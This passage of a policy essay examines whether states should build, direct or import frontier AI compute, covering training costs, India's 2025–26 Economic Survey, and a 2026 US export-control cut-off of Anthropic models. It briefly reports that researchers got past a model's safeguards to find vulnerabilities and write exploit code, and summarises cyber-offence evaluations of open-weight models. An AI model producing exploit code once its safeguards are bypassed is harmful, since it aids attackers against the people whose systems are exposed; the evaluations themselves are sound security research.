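The figures for Falcon, DeepSeek and Kimi come from the usual rule for estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 was a far better model than Falcon 180B despite being trained with slightly less computation, which shows how much skill and fifteen months of new methods can improve a model.

DeepSeek's final run also cost only about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding experiments and earlier research. V3 was close to what the trend in methods predicted, although people often cite its cost as proof that the frontier has become cheap. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues measured, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should take about a sixth of GPT-4's computation, which is what DeepSeek used. V3 was also more capable than the original GPT-4, so it did somewhat better than the trend. A skilled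 team can therefore follow the leaders closely for much less money, but this is no evidence that a state can overtake them by buying more chips.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht doubts that following the leader in AI will stay affordable. If a follower's costs remain a fixed percentage of the leader's, they grow just as fast, while most of the revenue goes to the leader. Leicht also thinks a new kind of AI is unlikely to offer followers a shortcut, because searching for new kinds of AI takes a lot of computing power too, and the large laboratories have repeatedly found new approaches themselves.

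European governments are about to test this with a public-private laboratory for frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that they have agreed to set it up with initial funding of just over €1 billion, and that it is planned to start in the second quarter of 2027. If the laboratory spent all of that on compute in one year, it would be spending roughly a fiftieth of what OpenAI committed to spending in 2026. By the earlier formula for a smaller spender, its models would be a little under two years behind, assuming that training runs take the same share of both budgets and the staff are equally good.

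Having the money to buy chips also does not guarantee their delivery. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions. A state that needs another government's permission to get chips cannot be sure of reaching the frontier.

### What an owner gains over a customer

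Demand for frontier models is no longer in doubt. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, which superforecasters had not expected even by the end of the year. It is less certain that these companies can make a profit. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on less than $4 billion of revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times its annualised revenue at the time.

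Losses like these may be a sensible investment for a leading company whose sales are growing so fast, but they are much harder to justify for a state project that enters the market later with a weaker model and fewer customers.

Tax revenue looks modest by comparison. If frontier developers made a 20% profit on $100 billion of sales, the American federal corporate tax of 21% would bring in about $4 billion a year, or about a ninth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Taxes on salaries and share gains would add to the total, but the state could collect all these taxes from a successful private company without owning anything.

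The economic benefits of early use could be larger. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes experiments with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks in which each year of frontier progress cut the time people needed by 8%. It projects from these results that productivity would grow by about 20% over ten years if the mix of work in the economy did not change. At that rate, an economy that always used year-old models would produce a little under 2% less than one that used the newest. For a country with a GDP of $3 trillion, that is about $55 billion a year.

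Leicht makes a related argument about competition. Companies with slightly worse AI may lose markets, and a government with weaker AI than its attackers may fail to defend its networks. But both arguments are reasons to use the best models, and a customer can usually do that as soon as the developer releases them. At most, ownership adds access between the developer's first internal use and the public release. Early access can matter, as it did for the Navier–Stokes proof. The computation cost millions of dollars, which many governments could pay, but only OpenAI had the model. A state gets early access only if it has a right to use the unreleased model, and owning the data centre doesn't provide that right.

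A state that tries to own a frontier model and falls short could end up with worse AI than a state that buys access to one. Leicht warns that governments protect national champions by steering public contracts to them or putting extra rules on foreign rivals, so that offices and companies have to use inferior products. A failing project can also go on for years because ministers don't want to admit that they wasted the first few hundred million.

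The better argument for ownership is that it gives a state influence over the technology. Whoever controls a frontier model decides who can use it and what it will refuse to do, while a customer can only negotiate and may lose access altogether. However, a government can get much of this influence by regulating a private developer in its jurisdiction.

An owner's lead may not last, either. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for the first AI able to replace human AI researchers, and perhaps its weights. A state-owned project would face the same threat and would have to pay for much stronger security before it could count on keeping its lead.

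### What the capacity is worth otherwise

A buyer can probably rent out spare chips while the shortage of 2026 lasts. But if general AI fails to arrive and investors lose confidence, every company that built for it will have spare chips at the same time, and their value will fall just when the state needs to recover its money. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, of which roughly $26 billion goes on computing hardware. At the usual rate of depreciation, that hardware would be worth about $10 billion after three years, or $5 billion if a slump halved prices. The buildings and power supply, which cost the other $12 billion, would keep their value only if somebody still wanted a data centre there.

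Reusing the chips for specialised systems would take up very little of the capacity. At 35% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do as much computation in about thirteen seconds as it took to train Europe's AI weather model. A country would have to train an enormous number of such models to keep a comparable site busy. Running general-purpose models for millions of people could fill it, but the state would need customers on a scale that few governments have planned for.

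A large cluster without those customers would end up in what Leicht calls "No Man's Land". He thinks the planned shares of the AI compute market are too small to support the reply that some share of such an important market is bound to be useful later, which a supporter might make. He estimated in 2025 that the EU's gigafactories and France's projects would together provide perhaps 2% of the world's AI compute in early 2027. If the first clusters find no buyers, he expects political support for the next ones to collapse, which would remove the option to expand.

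### Where all five premises hold

A weak premise does not by itself defeat the argument, since a very large prize can justify a gamble. Let p be the chance that general AI comes in time, compute is the main limit and this state reaches the frontier. Let C be the cost of the site and R what it is worth if the plan fails. Building makes sense if the gain from owning the frontier is greater than:

R + (C − R) ÷ p

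For the one-gigawatt site, C is $38 billion and R is about $22 billion without a slump. The expert panel gave general AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039. If there is also an even chance that compute is the main limit, a leading state with an 80% chance of reaching the frontier has a p of 8% and would need to gain about $220 billion. A state with a 10% chance has a p of 1% and would need about $1.6 trillion. These probabilities are illustrative, and the calculations leave out staff, running costs and rental income. One site would also be too little for the frontier by 2030, so the true thresholds are probably higher.

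The United States is the only country for which all five premises are reasonably strong. It has the chips, the researchers, the leading companies and a market large enough to use spare capacity. But its biggest technology companies already buy huge numbers of chips, so on this argument the federal government has more reason to provide grid connections and permits than to buy chips itself. China has the engineers, the home market and a record of staying close behind the leaders, but export controls make it much less certain that more money will buy enough advanced chips.

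The Gulf states can pay for large clusters and power them quickly, but they depend on American permission for the chips and have few of the researchers they would need, so their case for building rests on renting out capacity. Britain, Germany, Japan and similar economies could use general AI as profitably as anyone, but none has shown how it would reach the frontier alone. A European bloc could raise enough money if its members were willing to commit far more than €1 billion and put one team in charge of it. Smaller countries cannot afford even one site of the size that the leaders now use, so the argument fails for them regardless of ownership.

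## The argument for directing limited computing power to chosen uses

A country that cannot reach the frontier of AI still has to decide how to use the chips it can get. Chapter 14 of India's Economic Survey for 2025–26 makes the fullest official argument for directing them to specific uses. Economists in the finance ministry write the Survey each year, and their advice does not bind the ministries that spend the money.

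The argument is that India is short of capital, advanced chips, electricity and water, so a frontier project would take them from other needs. Most of the value of AI comes from using it, and a country can do that without owning a frontier model. Small models for particular sectors are enough for many uses. Because India is starting late, it can also avoid the mistakes of the countries ahead of it.

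### What a frontier project would displace

The clearest obstacle for India is money. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, roughly 35 times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The Survey also argues that money would probably not be enough, because India faces export restrictions on the most advanced processors and its companies do relatively little basic AI research.

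The argument is weaker for private investment. If a foreign company builds a data centre in India, the government could not otherwise have spent that money on clinics. The project still uses electricity that households and factories want, and it can destabilise the grid. The Survey gives the example of Northern Virginia in July 2024, when data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid at once and operators narrowly avoided a blackout.

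Water seems to be a local problem, judging by the Survey's own figures, though the Survey treats it as an especially tight limit. It says an AI data centre consumes up to two million litres a day, enough for about 15,000 people at India's urban planning standard of 135 litres each. That could rule out a site in a district whose wells are running dry. It matters much less nationally, because the Survey's figure for all the world's AI data centres, 560 billion litres a year, is less than a thousandth of what India withdraws, mostly for farming.

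### Spreading a technology or inventing it

History gives some support to the claim that value comes from use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions because they were faster at spreading a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, through their whole economies. A common alternative explanation is that they dominated the newest industries and took the profits. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and depends less on star inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local work.

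In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany dominated the chemical industry and European science was ahead of American science. But American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and the United States became the most productive large economy. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. In Ding's account, the United States stayed ahead because its businesses adopted computers more widely and its universities trained more software engineers.

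Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and American growth had other causes, including a huge domestic market. General AI could also break the pattern by doing much of the engineering work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies such as the electric motor. A shortage of engineers would then matter less, and access to the best model would matter more.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn apply similar reasoning to American policy in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. They argue that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that Washington's fixation on it distracts from putting existing AI to work in government, the armed forces and the economy. They warn that China is concentrating on adoption. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken their argument about timing. Their case for adoption is less affected, because an office that has organised its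 records and trained its staff will also be quicker to use later AI systems.

### What adoption has brought so far

Most large organisations now use AI, but few have gained much from it. The Survey cites a McKinsey poll of 1,993 firms in which 88% used AI in at least one part of the business in 2025, up from 55% in 2023. Only 7% of the firms using AI had fully deployed it. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, yet over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

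Gains are larger in some individual jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and that the least experienced gained most. But Humlum and Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that AI users in eleven Danish occupations exposed to AI saved only about 3% of their working time, and that their earnings and hours did not measurably change. Both studies cover much weaker models than those on sale at the end of 2026.

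These results partly support the Survey. Firms had access to good models and still gained little, so owning a better one would probably not have helped them much. However, the claim that most of the value will come from use remains largely unproven for whole economies. A long delay before the gains appear would not be unusual. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about 50% two decades later.

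The Survey's Indian examples are promising, but the evidence for them is thin. They include portable devices for oral cancer screening, sensors that warn of landslides in the Himalayas, and farming networks that have improved market access for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states. Another project monitors 18 classrooms in three schools in the city of Pimpri-Chinchwad. The Survey reports higher student engagement there but gives no comparison group. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that the IndiaAI Mission had produced 62 prototypes and 20 deployed systems by August 2026, but these counts do not show how many people use the systems or what they gain.

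The Survey also expresses concern about fast adoption, which is in tension with Ding's theory. Its economists modelled employment in American professional, business and information services from 2016 to mid-2025. Since the end of 2022, each increase in economic output has brought fewer new jobs in those sectors than before, a change they did not find in the rest of the private sector. They do not claim that AI caused it. But India earns much of its export income from similar work, so the Survey proposes a council that would sort AI uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". A country that follows this advice may protect jobs at home but lose contracts to foreign competitors.

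### Small models and a late start

The Survey recommends models small enough to run on phones and personal computers, partly to avoid the queue for data-centre chips. It cites Belcak and colleagues in support, but they looked only at the software inside AI agents and kept large models for harder requests. Phones are also only a partial answer in India, where, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), hundreds of millions of people still use feature phones, which cannot run a language model. A voice service for them needs chips in a data centre.

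Late starters supposedly avoid the power-hungry systems, heavy debts and uncertain revenue that early movers have taken on. They do benefit from falling prices, but the point about revenue is now weaker because OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales grew so fast in the months after the Survey appeared.

Latecomers also cannot learn everything by watching others. The Survey describes "underground knowledge" about building models, which people rarely write down, and calls for India to recruit people who have worked on large models. It acknowledges that frontier efforts already under way will produce process knowledge that helps smaller projects too. This is a good reason to fund one or two serious training teams, even if their models trail the leading ones.

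A second and more important qualification is the Survey's conclusion that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", because a country that relies on foreign companies for AI is exposed to changes in geopolitics. The Survey also considers complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor efficient, so it advises India to build some things and import others, rather than buy AI abroad and spend the savings elsewhere. It does not estimate how much computing power this requires.

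### Whether limited capacity is enough

Anton Leicht warns that a company with slightly worse AI can lose its market, but this risk applies only to some uses. A landslide-warning system has no foreign competitor, and it is worth having if it works. An Indian software exporter bidding against a firm with a newer model may lose the whole contract, and India's software and business-service exports are worth more than $200 billion a year. Exporters therefore need the best models available, which for now means buying access to them. Small domestic models are much better suited to public services and sensitive work than to exports.

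Choosing uses first does not guarantee that a state will need little computing power, because adoption itself can take a lot. If 100 million Indians each received 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, a day from a public assistant, fewer than 200 H100 chips running constantly could serve them, or perhaps a thousand to cope with busy hours. This assumes an 8-billion-parameter model, with which one H100 can produce 13,000 tokens a second. But if India's roughly five million IT workers each had AI agents writing a million tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, they would need about 38,000 H100s running constantly, as many chips as India's whole subsidised pool contains. Neither estimate includes the computing power needed to read documents or recognise speech.

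A country that waits until it has chosen its uses may also find no chips for sale, a risk that the Survey's own simulation points to. Buying early insures against this. Ten thousand H100-class chips cost $300 million to $500 million and lose about 28% of their value in the first year, so buying them a year too early costs roughly $85 million to $140 million in lost value, before power and staff. That may be reasonable for services a country could not interrupt, but not for a programme that has not identified any users.

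### Who does the choosing

Officials may also choose badly. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised computing under the IndiaAI Mission. Companies building foundation models, the general models that others adapt, received about 83% of the 12.75 billion rupees committed. Government departments and public companies received 12.5%, and researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, with some researchers getting only 18 rupees.

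Training a large model takes far more computing power than running a student's experiment, so a lopsided split does not prove favouritism. The researchers' tiny share is more worrying because the pool has had spare chips. The split also differs from what the Survey recommended, although the mission backs some small models.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan add the security of AI providers as an example of a need that selection committees can overlook. Criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers from these providers for about $1,000 a terabyte, and the data includes login tokens and the internal network addresses of banks. India has no mature security standard for AI providers and few companies that check them.

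In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government should change what it subsidises. Sahdev objects that computing takes over 40% of the mission's budget even though it gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will pay to collect data in India's smaller languages. Whether anyone else will pay is a sound test for public spending. But chips can remain scarce in any one year even if the price of a given capability falls over several years, so a team with excellent data may still need help getting hardware.

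### India's policy in 2026

A month after the Survey appeared, India showcased domestic models at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company with government-subsidised chips, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, later cited Sarvam's models in Parliament, along with a speech model from Gnani and multilingual models from BharatGen, a university-led project.

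India also signed an agreement at the summit to host a supercomputer. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) explains that the Emirati company G42 will build it with the American chip company Cerebras. The Emirates will provide the money, the United States the chips, and India the rules on data, an arrangement Joshi calls "managed interdependence". The planned 8 exaFLOPS would match about 8,000 H100s if both figures use the same number format. The project gives India more capacity but does not make it less dependent on American technology, since American firms also supplied all of the roughly 38,000 chips in the existing pool.

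In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models from foreign users. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes two responses. Some people proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, while others wanted India to make more use of open-source and Chinese models.

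Each year the fund would spend almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget. That is about a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Under the earlier formula for a smaller spender, this would put Indian models about a year behind the frontier. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because the fund would also have to pay for staff and data. Open-weight models cost almost nothing to obtain, so most of the money could go towards running them.

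The government did not announce such a fund. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that it asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to look for gaps in the country's AI strategy. The next phase of the mission would include more data centres in India. Sarvam raised $300 million the same month in a round led by the IT company HCLTech. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government was set to receive 1–2% of the company in return for subsidised computing. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation. It would give taxpayers a small share in any success, but it would also give the government a financial reason to favour Sarvam over other suppliers.

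The public argument has had two main voices. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, wants the country to become the world's "AI use-case capital". He argues in IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised" and that value then moves to applications. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, replies that a country which rents its AI risks becoming a "digital colony". He compares exporting data and importing intelligence to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth.

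Nilekani and Raghavan both want AI that people can talk to in Indian languages, but they differ over who should own the underlying models. The price of any fixed level of capability has fallen, which supports Nilekani's argument, but the newest models have become more expensive to run. Raghavan's complaint about data applies mainly to consumer chatbots, because business contracts usually forbid the provider from training on a customer's data. Sarvam now plans a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and biology, which Raghavan says small models cannot handle. Both men also have a commercial interest, since Sarvam sells models and Infosys sells services that apply them.

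In November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own and other companies' models on chips in India. Some of those models are Chinese, and critics asked why a company with public support was offering them. The government denied any misuse, and Sarvam replied that it ran the service on privately funded chips, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). The service suggests that even India's best-known model builder expects customers to want foreign models as well as its own.

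Official policy at the end of the year borrows from both men. Vaishnaw told reporters in November that India was focused on becoming "the application capital of the world", with emphasis on farming, health care and education. He also says in Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* that the government is finalising plans for an Indian GPU. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reports that the cabinet had already approved 1.27 trillion rupees for semiconductors in July. That is about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, so the largest sum goes to chip supply rather than applications.

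The models the ministry released in early November are closer to the Survey's advice. webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026) reports that the ministry promoted them for specialised work and for secure sites without an internet connection. But according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), officials are also considering a much broader rule telling critical government departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models altogether.

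One official defended domestic models by saying that some had reached 80% of the leading models' capacity, but did not name a test. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 20% may include the hardest tasks, such as finding flaws in military software. A ban would make more sense for foreign services that a supplier can switch off than for open-weight models running on India's own machines. The IT ministry had promised an AI consultation paper by early November, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was still not out.

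## Whether a country can rely on AI models built abroad

A country with modest computing capacity has to buy or download its best models from abroad. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models, with no exception for allies, and one of them stayed offline everywhere for nearly three weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

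That Friday Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

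Amazon raised the concern after its researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, attackers lost little when Fable was blocked. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

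On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos again. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Its new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when foreign partners could have access to Mythos.

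Lawyers had not expected the Commerce Department to use export controls this way. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided they received no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A victory in court would give foreign customers only limited protection, because Congress could still pass the bill.

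### What customers lost

The public had used Fable for only three days, so few services can have depended on it for long. But some businesses had built it into their work, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that they had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers using the models through large cloud companies also lost access, because the order applied to the developer whichever cloud they used. Most had no claim for compensation. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable.

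Losing access to Mythos probably mattered more to governments. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to search for vulnerabilities. Defenders abroad therefore already knew what this kind of model could do, and then saw American organisations regain access to the newer version before they did.

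European politicians from rival parties argued against depending on foreign AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. President Emmanuel Macron said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists calls for AI sovereignty from the French centrist Gabriel Attal and from Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders on the far right. Within three days of the order, the French AI and Digital Council described it in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as another step towards normalising such cut-offs.

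*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that the cut-off was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. American users lost the models as well, and the article suggests that officials used export controls because no other legal tool was ready. That fits the evidence on Fable, which came back for everyone on the same day, but is less convincing for Mythos. The motive matters mainly for predicting the next cut-off, since a hospital that loses a model is harmed whether or not Europe was the target. If the cause was a security fear about a new model, the newest models are most at risk and older ones are fairly safe.

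### What Washington has promised

S. Krishnan, the top official in India's IT ministry, reported the clearest assurance after raising the issue in Washington in late June. He told Seth (2026) that American officials had said access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*). This is an Indian official's account of the conversation, and Krishnan called the assurance an "understanding".

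But Lutnick's letters keep a written power to withdraw access, which matters more than a spoken promise not to use it. On 26 June, the day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June also allowed the department to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which include cooperating with the government on protocols for future models.

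Even if the United States keeps its promise, the promise covers only models that foreigners have already received. Krishnan said the Americans were looking at ways to review models before release. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show new models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models the public gets and which go only to approved users. Foreign customers may therefore lose models suddenly less often but get new ones late more often. A delay does less damage than a withdrawal because nobody has yet built a service on the model, but it still leaves foreign defenders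 behind American ones.

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework would have been more predictable. It would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models and given eighteen close allies preferential access. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 without replacing it, so there was no list of allies to exempt in June 2026.

### Price rises, rationing and cut-offs

Before June, Leicht distinguished three ways a country's supply of imported AI can fail. Each needs a different remedy, so a government that prepares for the wrong one can spend a lot of money without becoming safer.

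The mildest risk is that suppliers raise prices or keep their best version for customers who pay more. A government can make it easier to switch suppliers by writing its software to work with several models and avoiding data-centre deals that tie it to one developer. Competition already limits prices to some extent, and a country can benefit from that without having its own data centre. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot's model, launched in October, cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored slightly lower on a widely used index, 55 against 58.

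Rationing is harder to avoid. A supplier short of chips may serve its home market first or use the chips to train its next model. Contracts offer limited protection, because the supplier can always claim a shortage that the contract does not cover. Leicht recommends buying from providers in several countries, so that one shortage does not affect them all. Domestic chips also help, because a foreign supplier cannot divert them, but the country has to pay for them even when supply is plentiful.

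A complete cut-off from foreign models is the most serious risk, and Leicht thinks no importer can remove it at a reasonable price. A country can limit the damage by running its most sensitive systems in secure data centres at home. It can also help keep a somewhat weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, in business among close allies.

Most customers could handle the cut-off ordered in June as they would a price rise, by switching models. Anyone whose software allowed this could have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening. But OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later shows that two American suppliers are not fully independent. Switching between them protects customers against a company's decisions but gives little protection against the US government's.

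Leicht also expected a total cut-off to ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time, which would make it a last resort. The June cut-off damaged trust, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue the next month. A short cut-off of a few models evidently harms the exporter much less than a total one, so importers should expect short, partial cut-offs more often.

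### Open-weight models as insurance

A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer or its government decides. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes such a model as a base that providers cannot change or retire. This protection is less useful the further open-weight models trail closed ones in capability.

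In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days pass before an open-weight model matches a closed model's score. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for general ability and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete.

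| Source | What it measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
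| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

So the fallback is a good general model from three or four months ago, or a cybersecurity model from about half a year ago. Four months is still a noticeable difference. Epoch AI compares the average gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also measured a general gap of about three months in October 2025, so there is no clear trend. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but it compared open models with closed ones from before Mythos Preview, which was a large jump. All these figures leave out models that developers have not released.

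The earlier estimate was that using year-old models would cost a $3 trillion economy about $55 billion a year. A lag of three or four months would therefore cost it roughly $14 billion to $18 billion, and only in years when it has lost access to closed models. If the chance of losing access for a whole year were one in ten, the expected loss would be under $2 billion. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. On these figures, building a frontier model purely to avoid a cut-off would cost far more than the cut-off. The calculation covers ordinary economic work but not national security, where being a few months behind an attacker could do much more damage.

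### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of the model's hacking skills. They used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

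| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | well above Kimi K3 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | not given | 6 or 7 in 10 |

In a simulation, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network without help once the testers had let it in, but it could not do the hardest work. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting any of these tasks.

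The comparison with closed models somewhat overstates what a country would lose by relying on a fallback. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary foreign customers get the models with safeguards on. Fable, for example, passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A defender who needs to test an attack on their own network may get more help from a less capable model that doesn't block the request.

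However, attackers can download the same weights. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Developers of closed models can give defenders a head start by letting trusted organisations use a new ability months before an open model has it. A country that has only open models doesn't get this head start, because attackers get each new ability at the same time.

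Much defensive work does not depend on that head start. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through activity logs, deciding which software to patch first and reviewing code, all of which a slightly older model can do. They also note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A government with such failings would gain more from fixing them than from a newer model.

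### Who can withhold the next version

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after the test, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, under a licence it wrote itself. It sold the next model, K3.1 Pro, as an online service first and promised that the weights would follow twelve days later. Moonshot chose this short delay, and a company that finds it can earn more from the service could extend the delay or stop publishing weights.

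Governments could also restrict access. Reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted a lobbying campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies asking for continued access, followed two days later by a joint statement from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for the other side that week. According to Mozilla, the US government had considered a ban and decided against it by September.

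An American ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese open models, and Washington could press allies to follow, but copies already downloaded abroad would remain. Based on Raschka's figures, a country that complied would probably have to rely on models about six months behind the frontier instead of three, because the best American open model is 84 days further behind than the best Chinese one.

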